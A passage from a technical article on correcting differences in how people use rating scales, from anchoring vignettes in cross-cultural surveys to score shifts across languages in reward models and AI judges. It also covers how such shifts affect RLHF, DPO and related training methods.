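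Question order can affect answers differently across cultures, and this difference doesn't resemble an offset or a spread. In one experiment that Baumgartner and Weijters describe, German and Chinese participants rated their satisfaction with their studies and with life as a whole. When the question about life came first, the two answers correlated at about 0.5 in both countries. When the question about studies came first, the correlation was 0.78 in Germany and 0.36 in China. The Chinese participants were apparently more careful not to repeat what they had just said, so they took "life as a whole" to mean the rest of life. A form that asks whether a response is accurate and then how good it is overall could have the same problem.

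### Judging against one's own group

People's judgments also depend on what they are used to. *Are PISA 2022 Creativity-Related Self-Reports Comparable Across Education Systems?* lists reference-group effects, in which people compare themselves with those around them, among the threats to international comparisons.

The economist Amartya Sen observed that among Indian states, Kerala has the longest life expectancy and the best literacy, yet its people report the most illness. People in Bihar, where medical care is poor and lives are short, report the least. Americans report even more illness than Keralans do. These reports alone would suggest that Bihar is the healthiest of the three. Similarly, an annotator who has only used chatbots that write their language badly may give top marks to an answer that others would find mediocre.

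A common correction is to standardize the ratings within each culture. *Identifying differences in the experience of (in)authenticity* did this by subtracting each culture's average across all questions and dividing by its standard deviation. This removes response styles but, like subtracting each rater's average, also removes any real difference in overall level between cultures.

### Political influence in China and Mexico

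King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, proposed measuring differences in standards instead of assuming there are none. They asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. The five possible answers ranged from "no say at all" to "unlimited say".

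The Chinese participants reported having more say in government than the Mexican participants did. This was hard to believe in 2002, when Mexican voters had recently removed their long-ruling party in a free election and Chinese citizens had no comparable power.

The participants also answered the same question about five imaginary people who lacked clean drinking water. Alison, at the top of the scale, supports an opposition candidate who has promised to fix the problem and looks likely to win. Jane, in the middle, could vote for a similar candidate but thinks voting is futile because the government is certain to win. Moses, at the bottom, can't vote, believes no one in government cares, and suffers in silence.

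Moses has the same amount of influence no matter who reads about him, so if Chinese participants say he has "a little say" and Mexican participants say he has none, the difference must come from how they use the answer options. King and colleagues therefore compared each person's self-rating with that person's ratings of the vignettes. This reversed the result, with Mexicans now having more political influence than the Chinese. About 40% of the Chinese participants had rated their own influence below Moses's.

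### The recode

The simplest version of the method replaces a self-rating with its position among the person's own vignette ratings. With two vignettes there are five possible positions:

| Self-rating | Recoded value |
|---|---|
| Below the lower vignette | 1 |
| Equal to the lower vignette | 2 |
| Between the two | 3 |
| Equal to the higher vignette | 4 |
| Above the higher vignette | 5 |

Each extra vignette adds two positions, so J vignettes give 2J + 1.

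Suppose Ana rates her own influence 3 and the two vignettes 1 and 2. Ben rates his own influence 4 and the vignettes 3 and 5. Ben's self-rating is higher, but Ana thinks she has more influence than either person in the vignettes, while Ben puts himself between them. Ana's recoded value is 5 and Ben's is 3, so recoding reverses their order.

If we treat the steps on each person's scale as equal, we can also calculate how far apart they are:

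level = (self-rating − lower vignette) / (higher vignette − lower vignette)

This puts the lower vignette at 0 and the higher one at 1 for everyone. Ana's level is (3 − 1) / (2 − 1) = 2, and Ben's is (4 − 3) / (5 − 3) = 0.5. Subtracting the lower vignette's rating corrects for each person's offset, and dividing by the distance between the vignette ratings corrects for their spread.

The recode doesn't need equal steps, but it can lose information. Ana would get a 5 whether she rated herself 3, 4 or 5, because all three are higher than her ratings of both vignettes. Someone who gave both vignettes and themselves a 3 could belong at 2, 3 or 4. *Using Anchoring Vignettes to Adjust Self-Reported Personality* notes that some people also put the vignettes in the wrong order. King and colleagues treat these cases as ties.

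Careless ratings matter more here than in an ordinary survey, because an error in a vignette rating changes the whole scale. If Ben gave the higher vignette a 4 instead of a 5, his recoded value would rise from 3 to 4 and his calculated level from 0.5 to 1, even though his self-rating stayed the same.

### Thresholds that depend on the person

King and colleagues also developed a statistical version that allows for random error. It assumes that people perceive a level on a continuous scale and choose an answer based on which thresholds that level falls between. For example, two people who both know they are 45 might describe their age differently because their thresholds differ. One might choose "elderly" in a country where few people live past 60, and the other "middle-aged" in a country where most people reach 80.

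In the model, a person chooses answer k if

threshold k−1 < actual level + random error < threshold k

The thresholds depend on the person's characteristics, V, which here are country, age, sex and education:

threshold 1 = γ₁V

threshold k = threshold k−1 + exp(γₖV)

The weights γ show how much each characteristic moves the thresholds. The exponential is always positive, which keeps the thresholds in order.

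Self-ratings alone can't determine these weights reliably. Self-ratings leave a free constant between countries, much as same-prompt comparisons leave one between prompts. Vignettes remove this constant because the model assigns each vignette the same level for all respondents. A difference in how respondents in two countries rate Moses must then come from their thresholds, and the model applies the same thresholds to their self-ratings.

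The model estimated that Chinese participants were 0.67 units above Mexicans of the same age, sex and education without the vignettes, but 0.36 units below them with the vignettes. One unit is the standard deviation of the random error. The Chinese threshold between "no say" and "a little say" was 1.06 units lower than the Mexican one, so Chinese participants needed much less influence to say they had a little.

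No one can measure political influence independently, so King and colleagues also tested the method on eyesight. They asked people in China and Slovakia how much difficulty they had recognizing someone across the road, and gave half of them an eye chart test. The test showed clearly worse vision in China. Uncorrected self-ratings showed almost no difference between the countries, but ratings corrected with the vignettes also showed worse vision in China. The chart and the model use different units, so this doesn't show whether the size of the correction was right.

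The statistical version takes less work because only some participants need to rate the vignettes, but it gives the same thresholds to everyone with the same recorded characteristics. This is a serious limitation if individuals vary more than groups do. In PluriHarms, for example, the raters' characteristics explained little of the variation in harm ratings, so a model based on them might leave most differences between annotators uncorrected.

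### Two assumptions

Both versions assume response consistency and vignette equivalence. Response consistency means that people rate themselves and the vignettes by the same standard. It fails if, for example, people expect more of themselves than of a stranger. Vignette equivalence means that everyone sees the same level in a vignette, apart from random error.

Vignette equivalence can fail in ways that researchers don't foresee. King and colleagues considered describing a very healthy person as someone who could run 20 kilometers. In interviews, some people in sub-Saharan Africa said that anyone who would consider running so far must be peculiar or mentally ill. They judged this person less healthy than someone who could run only five kilometers.

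The vignettes in PISA 2012, a round of the international survey of 15-year-old students, may have a similar problem. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* says the survey used them to address differences in response style between countries. One set described three mathematics teachers, and students said how far they agreed that each was concerned about students' learning. The best teacher set homework every other day and always returned the answers before examinations. The middle one also returned the answers in time but set homework only once a week, and the worst set it once a week and never returned the answers. Where teachers set homework every day, students might think that even the best of these three was doing too little. If so, their lower ratings would look like a stricter use of the scale but would partly reflect a different idea of good teaching.

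### Tests of the assumptions

In *Slipping Anchor?*, Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and colleagues proposed a test for each assumption. If everyone sees the same levels in the vignettes, the perceived distance between any two vignettes shouldn't vary systematically between groups. To test response consistency, researchers need objective measurements, such as walking speed. They use these to estimate the thresholds people apply to themselves, then compare those thresholds with the ones estimated from the vignettes.

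*Slipping Anchor?* rejected both assumptions for older English people's ratings of their physical and cognitive abilities, but a less demanding test in the same paper did not reject response consistency.

Hirve, Gómez-Olivé and colleagues (2013), in *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults*, applied such tests to a World Health Organization study of people aged 50 and over in eight African and Asian countries. About 9,400 people rated vignettes about mobility, and about 8,800 rated vignettes about memory and learning. Vignette equivalence failed between countries in both areas. For example, participants in Ghana and India gave the fourth of five memory vignettes almost the same average difficulty rating, about 3.5 out of 5. Ghanaians gave the fifth, which described the most severe problems, an average of 4.75, but Indians gave it 3.33, slightly less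 than they gave the fourth.

The failure was probably less serious for mobility. With thousands of participants, a test can detect differences too small to matter, and the estimated positions of the mobility vignettes differed little between countries. Mobility vignettes also passed the test within Ghana, Kenya, South Africa and India, so they might still help researchers compare people in the same country.

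Response consistency failed in all three countries where the team could test it. This evidence is weaker, because the mobility test covered only 293 people, 40 of them in India. The test also depended on walking speed and grip strength capturing everything relevant about a person's mobility. If these measures missed something that varies with age, such as joint pain, a real difference in health could look like a difference in standards. Hirve and colleagues still concluded that the vignettes couldn't be used to correct health ratings across these countries.

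Other results are mixed, especially for response consistency. Van Soest, Delaney and colleagues (2011), in *Validating the use of anchoring vignettes*, compared Irish students' ratings of their own drinking with more objective reports of it. The best-fitting model assumed response consistency, and the vignettes brought the two measures closer. *Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research* (2015) also found encouraging evidence for response consistency, but it found substantial failures of vignette equivalence between countries and between social classes. It concludes that the vignettes it evaluated did not make health ratings comparable between people.

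*Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes*, a study of patients' quality of life, found that the two assumptions partly conflict. A detailed description helps everyone picture the same patient, but it also makes the patient less like the reader, who may then apply a different standard than they use for themselves. *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes* (Hu, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that pictures seemed to satisfy response consistency better than text did, but it was still difficult to get different groups to interpret either kind of vignette in the same way.

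### Fixed examples for rating AI responses

In AI feedback, the vignettes would be a fixed set of responses that every annotator rates along with their other work. A developer would then record where each of an annotator's other ratings falls relative to their ratings of the fixed set. No published project appears to have corrected ratings of AI responses this way.

Anchoring vignettes don't depend on self-ratings, so they can also be used when annotators rate chatbot responses. Bakker, Edwards and colleagues (2014) used vignettes in *Anchoring the Experts* to compare the ideology of political parties across countries. Response consistency should be easier to achieve with chatbot responses, because annotators do the same task when they rate the fixed responses as when they rate the others. If the fixed responses are unlabeled, annotators can't apply a special standard to them.

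The design resembles the common set of responses that psychometricians recommend for the many-facet Rasch model. Both assume that a shared response has the same quality for everyone. A common set can be an ordinary sample of the work, while a developer would choose anchors that clearly represent a certain level of quality.

In King and colleagues' experience, vignettes help only if they separate the ratings that need correcting, so a set of terrible responses would reveal little about how annotators distinguish good from excellent. The team typically used five to seven vignettes, but found that two or three gave much of the benefit if their levels were close to those of the self-ratings. For an annotator who rates 200 responses, five anchors would add 2.5% to the work. Showing each anchor more than once would be sensible, since annotators may be as inconsistent as some PRISM participants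 were.

The position of the anchors also matters. Toker, Sarne and Schler studied how the reviews annotators have already seen bias their later judgments of sentiment. Showing annotators a carefully chosen set of reviews at the start reduced this bias, and the choice of reviews affected the result. Fixed examples used this way change how people rate. Since anchoring vignettes are meant to measure how people already rate, a developer using them for that purpose should probably scatter them through the work so that they don't set the standard for later ratings.

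The closest existing method in AI annotation may be that of Wadhwa and colleagues, in which GPT-4 rescales each rating according to the annotator's written explanation. They suggest it could also help collect human feedback for training, including from less experienced annotators. Unlike anchors, this method requires a written explanation for every rating, and the result depends on GPT-4 interpreting explanations from different cultures equally well.

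### When cultures disagree about the example

The Moses vignette describes someone who has little political influence by any reasonable standard. Chatbot responses whose quality is equally clear to everyone are much harder to find. Oh and colleagues point out that people in different cultures disagree about what makes a good response, and that using fixed reference examples often means assuming a single correct or dominant preference. In Korea, for instance, an email to a superior often opens with a remark about the season or the weather. An email that gets straight to the point may therefore be rude there, even if it would be good in the United States.

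Suppose a developer uses two emails to a superior as anchors. One is garbled, and American and Korean annotators both rate it 1. The other is brisk and clear, and the Americans rate it 4 while the Koreans rate it 2. Apart from this disagreement, the two groups use the scale the same way. The table shows their ratings after the developer corrects them with the formula used for Ana and Ben.

| Response | American rating | Korean rating | American corrected | Korean corrected |
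|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled email (lower anchor) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Brisk email (higher anchor) | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Another brisk email | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Clear summary of a train timetable | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The correction removes the real disagreement about brisk emails, because both groups' ratings of the second email become 1. It also creates a false disagreement about the timetable, which the groups had rated equally. A reward model trained on the corrected scores would predict that Koreans like brisk emails as much as Americans do.

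If the developer used the timetable summary as the higher anchor instead, the second brisk email would score 1 for the Americans and 0.33 for the Koreans, so the disagreement would remain. Anchors should therefore be based on things the cultures agree on, such as whether a sum is correct or whether a summary leaves out half the article.

But response consistency is less likely to hold with uncontested anchors. An annotator may be lenient about arithmetic and strict about insults, in which case their ratings of sums would be little help in correcting their ratings of insults. In their hate speech study, Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues found that annotators' strictness changed in this way between comments about different groups. Anchors on the same topic would capture the change, but correcting for it would mean treating it as a difference in scale use, when it may reflect a sincere judgment.

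Testing the anchors would catch some failures. If Koreans and Americans rank five emails in a different order, the emails don't have the same quality for both groups. But if Americans rate three emails 2, 3 and 4 and Koreans rate them 1, 2 and 3, the order and the distances match. The Koreans may be stricter, or they may really find all three emails worse. The usual test of vignette equivalence can't distinguish these explanations because it uses only the distances between vignettes. King and colleagues recommend interviewing people about how they understood each vignette, which may be the only way to find out in this case.

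Contested examples may still be useful for diagnosis. If Korean annotators give timetables and sums the same ratings as Americans do but rate brisk emails lower, they probably aren't strict in general. The developer could leave their ratings unadjusted and treat the disagreement about emails as a difference in taste.

### Reference examples for AI judges

Some popular benchmarks for language models also use a fixed comparison point, by having an AI judge compare every model's answers with those of one reference model. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues tried 22 reference models and found that a poor choice could dramatically reduce agreement with human rankings. A mediocre model makes a better reference than an outstanding one. This fits the advice about vignettes, since comparisons with a model that beats nearly all the others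 reveal little about how those others differ.

*Interpretive Anchoring for Culturally Situated LLM Evaluation*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, gives an AI judge examples that people have already labeled. Its method, DA-RAC, finds examples similar to each case and gives the closest ones the most weight. It also flags cases that look difficult so that a person can review them. On standard tests of AI judges, DA-RAC improved calibration compared with using no examples, a written rubric or the same examples every time.

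The paper describes its experiments as a probe of how judges depend on reference examples. Despite its title, it doesn't test whether the method makes scores comparable between cultures. The examples also differ in role from vignettes, because they guide the judge before it gives a score. The judge will therefore reproduce the standards of whoever labeled them.

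## Reward model and AI judge scores across languages

An anchoring vignette works only if everyone sees the same quality in it. A translated answer can play a similar role for reward models and AI judges. If one model scores the same answer in many languages and the translations are equally good, any gap in the scores comes from the language. In a test of this kind published in July 2026, Zhou and colleagues found that, across 23 languages, answers tended to score higher in languages with less text on the web. The test can't show how the models treat different cultures, because the content stays the same.

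### One answer in 23 languages

The answers came from RewardBench, which is in English, and from a translated version described in *M-REWARDBENCH* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024). Each item pairs a better answer with a worse one. Zhou and colleagues scored only the worse answers, because the better ones get similar scores. They used 100 items per language in each of four categories: chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning.

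Four AI judges rated the answers on a scale of 1 to 5. Their average ranged from 3.20 for Italian to 3.71 for Hindi, with English near the bottom at 3.25. Four reward models showed a similar pattern. On a standardized scale, Greek had the highest average (0.54) and English the lowest (−0.54).

The reward models tended to give higher scores to languages with less web text. A language's average score had a rank correlation of −0.81 with its share of the pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The correlation was weaker for the AI judges. Some languages didn't fit the pattern, such as Indonesian, which scored slightly lower than French despite having less web text. The highest- and lowest-scoring languages were mostly the same across evaluators, but some pairs of evaluators had almost uncorrelated language averages. An offset measured for one evaluator may therefore be wrong for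 another.

Zhou and colleagues translated the judges' grading instructions along with the answers, so the wording of the instructions could have caused part of the shift in the judges' results. The reward models received no instructions, so this does not apply to them.

### One threshold for every language

Zhou and colleagues then considered a filter that accepts every answer scoring above a single threshold, set at the median score for each model and category. The table shows the gap in acceptance rates between the most and least accepted languages, averaged over the four reward models. The last column shows the gap after they subtracted each language's average score.

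| Category | Gap in percentage points | Gap after subtracting averages |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 33.8 | 13.5 |
| Hard chat | 43.0 | 13.0 |
| Reasoning | 20.1 | 7.5 |
| Safety | 36.9 | 12.2 |

A Skywork reward model scored two answers to the safety prompt "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?" in English and Ukrainian. In both languages, it correctly ranked the answer that challenges the premise above the one that accepts it. But it gave the worse answer −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian, so a filter with a threshold of 0 would block the English version and let the Ukrainian one through. These two versions of the same answer are about 8 points apart. If two different answers to one prompt were that far apart, the Bradley-Terry formula would predict a preference of more than 99.9% for the higher-scoring one.

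Pairwise accuracy doesn't measure shifts like this or offsets between prompts. Over the whole safety category, this reward model ordered 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian pairs correctly, yet it accepted 23% of the worse answers in English and 67% in Ukrainian. Not all of these worse answers were harmful, because the category also contains harmless prompts where the worse answer is a needless refusal. The figures therefore don't show how much more harmful content would get through in Ukrainian.

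The evaluators' average pairwise accuracy on chat and safety ranged from 80% to 91%, although the paper's abstract reports accuracy above 90%.

Subtracting each language's average score cut the acceptance gap from 33.4 to 11.6 points overall, so most of the gap behaves like an offset. Zhou and colleagues also report that the subtraction removed all differences between the languages' averages, and they treat this as confirmation that one offset per language captures those differences. But subtracting averages always makes the averages equal, so this result doesn't confirm that.

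The remaining gap has several possible sources. The spread of scores varies by language, with a standard deviation of 5.92 points in English and 4.69 in Persian. Some answers also score unusually high or low in particular languages, which accounts for about 19% of the variation in the corrected scores. With only 100 answers per language, this effect alone could, by a rough calculation, produce a gap of about 12 points between the highest and lowest of 23 languages. The remaining gap is therefore weak evidence that any language still has an advantage.

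Subtracting a language's offset is equivalent to giving that language its own threshold, and per-language thresholds depend on reliably identifying the language.

The eight evaluators date from 2024 and early 2025. Zhou and colleagues also tested two judges that they call "frontier", GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, on safety and hard chat. Language averages differed by 0.55 to 0.63 points for GPT-4.1-mini and by 0.71 to 1.28 points for Qwen3-32B. Acceptance gaps across the two judges ranged from 14 to 33 points. Both models came out in April 2025, more than a year before the paper, so these results are weak evidence of how large the shift is in the strongest models of late 2026.

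### Higher scores or a narrower range

Zhou and colleagues scored only the worse answers, so their results don't show whether good answers also score higher in languages with less data. *MM-Eval* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) scored both good and bad answers in 122 languages. Each prompt asked for a sample reading comprehension test. The good answer was a real test that human translators had translated into every language, and the bad answer combined passages, questions and answer options from different tests.

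Son and colleagues show that three evaluators, including the Skywork model from the free speech example, scored bad answers higher and good answers lower in languages with less web text. Prometheus 2, an AI judge, gave one good test a 5 in English and a 1 in Malayalam, with a comment about a flaw the test didn't have. It gave one of the jumbled tests a 1 in English and a 5 in Amharic.

This pattern is a difference in spread. The invented scores below show why it matters which kind of difference a language has.

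| | Good answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| English | 5 | 1 |
| Language with an offset of +1 | 6 | 2 |
| Language with half the spread | 4 | 2 |

The bad answer scores one point higher in both of the other languages than in English, so scores for bad answers alone don't show which language has the offset and which has half the spread. Subtracting one point from every score corrects the language with the offset. In the language with half the spread, it lowers the good answer from 4 to 3, which is two points below the English score instead of one.

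In Zhou and colleagues' data, some of the shift seems to be a narrowing of the gap between scores for good and bad answers. Raising every score in a language by the same amount would leave pairwise accuracy unchanged, but accuracy tended to be lower where bad answers scored higher. On chat, the Skywork model's average score for bad answers was lowest in English, where it ordered 99% of pairs correctly, and highest in Greek, where it ordered 85% correctly. Another reward model, URM, ordered only 56% of Hebrew chat pairs correctly, little better than chance, and its average score for bad answers in Hebrew was almost its highest for any language.

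Son and colleagues summarize the narrowing with a consistency index. For each language, they divide the gap between the average good and bad scores by the largest such gap in any language, then average the results. Gaps of 4, 3 and 2 points in three languages would give 1, 0.75 and 0.5, for an index of 0.75. The index can't detect an offset that shifts all of a language's scores equally, because the gap stays the same. Proprietary judges scored around 0.8 or higher, while open judges and reward models generally scored no higher than 0.6.

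The study used only 50 items per language and one kind of request, so the narrowing might be smaller for ordinary conversations. Scoring both answers in each M-RewardBench pair would be a simple way to test this.

### Are the translations equally good?

Gureja and colleagues made M-RewardBench by translating RewardBench with Google Translate. They then had people check the translations, and removed prompts that contained several errors or depended on English, such as a request for words that rhyme with "moon". Zhou and colleagues describe the benchmark as professionally translated by people, which contradicts the benchmark's own paper.

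Native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish checked a sample of the benchmark's answer pairs. The speakers agreed with the benchmark about which answer was better in 80–87% of the sampled pairs before the team refined the data, and in 94–98% afterward. Part of the improvement came from settling disagreements with the annotators, some of whom had preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. Like pairwise accuracy, the check can't detect when a translation makes both answers clumsier, or both smoother, without changing which is better.

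English is the only language in Zhou and colleagues' study with original text, which may help explain why it scored lowest with the reward models. This can't explain the differences among the other 22 languages, because their text was all translated by Google Translate. Google Translate probably makes more mistakes in languages with less data, but those languages scored higher, so poor translation seems an unlikely cause if evaluators penalize clumsy text.

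However, AI judges may favor machine-translated text. *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck* (2026) reports that GPT-4o favored it over human-written text, with little bias in high-resource languages and much more in low-resource ones. This bias could produce the pattern Zhou and colleagues found. It probably isn't the whole explanation, since Son and colleagues used human translations and still found that bad answers scored higher in low-resource languages.

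Translation software also affects the accuracy of reward models. Gureja and colleagues found that accuracy was 1–3% higher on text from Google Translate than on text from a weaker system. Rerunning the 23-language comparison with human translations, which they didn't test, would show how much of the shift comes from the software.

### Does uncertainty raise the score?

Zhou and colleagues suggest that a model applies a looser standard when it is less certain what good text looks like. They measured uncertainty with the base model behind each reward model. A language model processes text in pieces called tokens and assigns each one a probability. A token's "surprise" is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so a token with probability 0.5 has a surprise of 0.69 and one with probability 0.1 has a surprise of 2.30. An answer's total surprise is the sum over its tokens.

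With all four reward models pooled, a language's average surprise had a rank correlation of 0.81 with its average score. For individual reward models, the correlation ranged from 0.35 to 0.67. To test whether surprise explains the language effect, the team broke each score into parts:

score = content + β × surprise + language baseline + error

The baseline offset between languages remains after accounting for surprise. The team fitted regressions with surprise alone, language alone and both. Adding language to surprise significantly improved the fit in 15 of the 16 combinations of reward model and category, and in those 15 it explained a further 2–19% of the variation in scores. Uncertainty therefore explains at most part of the shift, and the study doesn't identify what causes the rest.

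If uncertainty raised scores in general, more surprising answers should also score higher within a single language. They mostly did for reasoning. For hard chat, more surprising answers scored significantly higher in all 23 languages under one reward model and significantly lower in all 23 under another.

The measure also has problems. With one Llama base model, total surprise averaged 9,441 in Hebrew and 3,603 in English, but the average per token was almost the same, at 34.0 and 33.5. Nearly all of the difference comes from Hebrew text splitting into more tokens. Reward models are known to favor long answers, so the number of tokens might explain the correlation even if uncertainty plays no role. The per-token figures are also strangely high, since a model that guessed uniformly among Llama's roughly 128,000 tokens would average only about 11.8.

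Zhou and colleagues found similar correlations with measures that don't use token probabilities. For two of the judges, disagreement among five repeated judgments of the same answer correlated with a language's average score (0.65 and 0.68). This makes a link between uncertainty and high scores more believable, but a correlation across 23 languages can't show that one causes the other.

The regressions also leave out the content term, even though every answer appears in all 23 languages. Giving each answer its own constant would have removed differences in content and length between answers and made the language effect easier to isolate.

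### Knowing a culture's norms

A reward model could score every language on the same scale and still have learned little about the cultures of the people who speak them. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced CARB, a benchmark that tests for this with 8,576 questions about customs, values, safety and idioms. The paper counts ten cultures and names them after languages, so "English" covers American and British culture, and "Arabic" covers Saudi, Iraqi and Jordanian culture.

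For each question, the evaluator picks the one good answer out of four. Language models wrote the good answers from notes about the right culture and the others from notes about a wrong one, such as notes on American customs for a question about China. Guessing would score 25%. The best evaluator, a Qwen3 model working as a judge, averaged 76.5%, and the best conventional reward model averaged 73.0%. Questions about values were the hardest.

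High accuracy on CARB doesn't mean that scores are comparable between cultures, because the evaluator only chooses among answers to the same question. It could get every question right and still score bad answers about Korean etiquette above good ones about German etiquette. Consistent scores don't show cultural knowledge either, since a model that gave every text the same score would be perfectly consistent.

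Zhang and colleagues tested consistency separately. For each language, they took 100 questions about customs, kept the prompt in its original language and translated the answer into ten languages. They then compared each translated answer's score with the score of the answer in the prompt's own language:

consistency = e^(−k × |difference in scores|)

If k is 1, consistency is 1 for equal scores, 0.37 for scores one point apart and 0.14 for scores two points apart. Stronger reward models were generally more consistent, but none was consistent for every prompt language. A reward model built on Qwen3 was most consistent for Chinese prompts, while two built on Llama and Gemma were biased toward English. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the mix of languages in the base models' training data caused these differences.

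This test partly measures how reward models score a mismatch between the language of the prompt and that of the answer, and a user who writes in Chinese has good reason to be unhappy with an answer in Spanish. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the mismatch lowers scores, but argue that some users want answers in another language. The mismatch may also explain why some reward models favored English in this test, although English scored lowest in Zhou and colleagues' study, where the prompt and answer were always in the same language.

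The formula also depends on the scale of each reward model's scores. Doubling all of a model's scores would double every difference and reduce its consistency without changing any rankings. Comparing reward models this way makes sense only if their scores are first put on a common scale.

Another experiment better separates the effect of cultural content from that of language. The team took answers in Arabic, Chinese and Spanish and changed the cultural claim, for example from saying that Chinese people value collectivism to saying that they value individualism. They compared the effect on the score with the effects of translating the answer, rewording it or removing the name of the culture. Changing the claim had the largest effect on scores from the strongest of five conventional reward models. The superficial changes had larger effects on scores from the other four, so those models' scores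 for a culture may depend heavily on the language of the answer.

Fully separating the effects of language and culture would require questions about one culture in several languages, and questions about several cultures in one language. Spanish is a natural place to start, since CARB includes both Spain and Mexico but reports them together. Translating a question about Mexican etiquette could reveal a language offset, but not whether a score of 5 for an answer to it means the same as a 5 for an answer about German etiquette, because those are answers to different prompts.

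## What incomparable scores do to training

A shift in scores between prompts or languages harms training only if the training method compares scores across them. The table shows how an offset or a change in spread across all of one prompt's scores affects each method.

| Training method | Effect of an offset | Effect of a change in spread |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the best of n answers to one prompt | None | None |
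| Direct preference optimization, which learns from choices between two answers | None | Only through how consistently raters choose |
| Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting | Adds noise | Changes how far the model moves |
| The same, with several rewards added together | Adds noise | Changes how much each reward counts |
| Reward-weighted regression, which copies high-scoring answers more strongly | Changes the prompt's weight | Changes the policy and the prompt's weight |
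| Keeping answers above one threshold, or the top answers across all prompts | Changes the selection | Changes the selection |
| Choosing training prompts by score | Changes the selection | Changes the selection |

### Why a prompt's offset cancels

Researchers call the language model in training the policy, and write π(y|x) for the probability that it gives answer y to prompt x. The reference policy, π_ref, is usually the same model before this stage of training. For each prompt, reinforcement learning from human feedback tries to maximize

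average score − β × KL(π, π_ref)

The KL divergence measures how far the policy π has drifted from the reference policy π_ref. It is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's answers, and it is zero if the policy hasn't changed. A larger constant β penalizes drift more.

The best possible policy has an exact formula, which Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, use as their starting point:

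π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here r(x, y) is the score, and Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. We can check the formula by rewriting the objective as β log Z(x) − β × KL(π, π*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy, so the objective is highest when the KL is smallest, which happens when π equals π*.

Adding an offset c(x) to every score for a prompt x multiplies both the numerators and Z(x) by exp(c(x)/β), so the factor cancels. The constant that Bradley-Terry training leaves undetermined therefore has no effect on the ideal policy.

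Changing the spread of a prompt's scores changes the ideal policy. If we multiply the scores by a, the exponent becomes a × r/β, which is the same as dividing β by a. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers to a tax question equally often, and they score 2 and 1. With β = 1, the ideal policy gives the better answer 73% of the time. Adding 100 to both scores leaves this at 73%, but doubling them to 4 and 2 raises it to 88%, as if β had been 0.5 for this prompt.

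Real projects often use a β of 0.1 or less, which makes the policy much more sensitive to the spread of scores. At 0.1, a one-point gap multiplies the odds of the better answer by about 22,000. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that errors that look minor in the reward model can grow in this way during later training. If the unit of the scores varied threefold between prompts, as it did between search queries in Schmidt and colleagues' work, some prompts would in effect have three times the β of others.

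A real network can't reach the ideal policy for every prompt, because all prompts share its parameters. A prompt's offset is still harmless on average, since it adds the same amount to the objective whatever the policy does. The spread matters more, because doubling it doubles the influence of that prompt's scores on the shared parameters.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same formula without a separate reward model. Solving for the score gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z(x). The second term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. DPO puts this difference into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the policy so that the formula predicts the raters' choices. Offsets therefore don't affect DPO. If a reward model labels the pairs, its spread doesn't either, because DPO uses only which answer won. But with human labels,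 a prompt on which raters choose more consistently produces a larger change in the policy, even if the real difference in quality is no larger. REBEL, a related method, fits the size of the score difference, so spread affects it but offsets don't.

Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores given to answers to the same prompt. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) turned it into a training method that generates several answers to each prompt, trains the model on the highest-scoring one, and repeats the process. It ranks the answers to each prompt separately, partly because reward models learn from comparisons within a prompt. One optional version subtracts a drift penalty from each score before ranking. The spread of the scores can then affect which answer ranks first, because doubling the scores halves the relative size of the penalty.

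### Giving some prompts more weight

Reward-weighted regression aims for the same ideal policy through supervised learning. It takes answers from the reference policy and trains the model to reproduce them, weighting each answer by exp(r/β). With β = 1, adding 2 to all of a prompt's scores multiplies its answers' weights by e², or about 7.4. In the earlier example, where two poems outscored two tax answers by five points, the poems would get about 148 times the weight of the tax answers.

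An offset wouldn't matter for a model with unlimited capacity, because the best policy for each prompt depends only on the relative weights of that prompt's answers, which the offset doesn't change. But a finite model has to compromise between prompts. Suppose it can learn only one typical answer length, and the ideal is 100 words for tax questions and 300 for poems. Minimizing the weighted squared error gives 200 words if the weights are equal, but 276 if the poems have an offset of 2. The tax answers get worse even though nobody decided that poems matter more. Stopping training early causes a similar problem, because the model learns the heavily weighted prompts first.

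Dividing every weight by Z(x) would remove the offset, but Z(x) is hard to estimate because the exponential magnifies the effect of rare answers with very high scores. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that if scores follow a standard normal distribution and β is 0.1, a reasonable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ sampled answers per prompt.

An offset can also waste computing power. One can sample from the ideal policy without training by generating answers from the reference policy and accepting each with probability exp(r/β − B), where B is an upper limit on r/β. If all prompts share one B and β is 1, a prompt whose scores are five points lower needs 148 times as many attempts per accepted answer, though the accepted answers are still correct samples. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single limit with one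 that adapts to the input and to the partly generated output. In a small test problem, this reached similar alignment with 12.5 times fewer queries to the model, but introduced a small sampling error.

### Selecting answers across prompts

Thresholds and pooled selection depend directly on offsets. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that trying to remove the offsets by subtracting each prompt's average score made selection worse.
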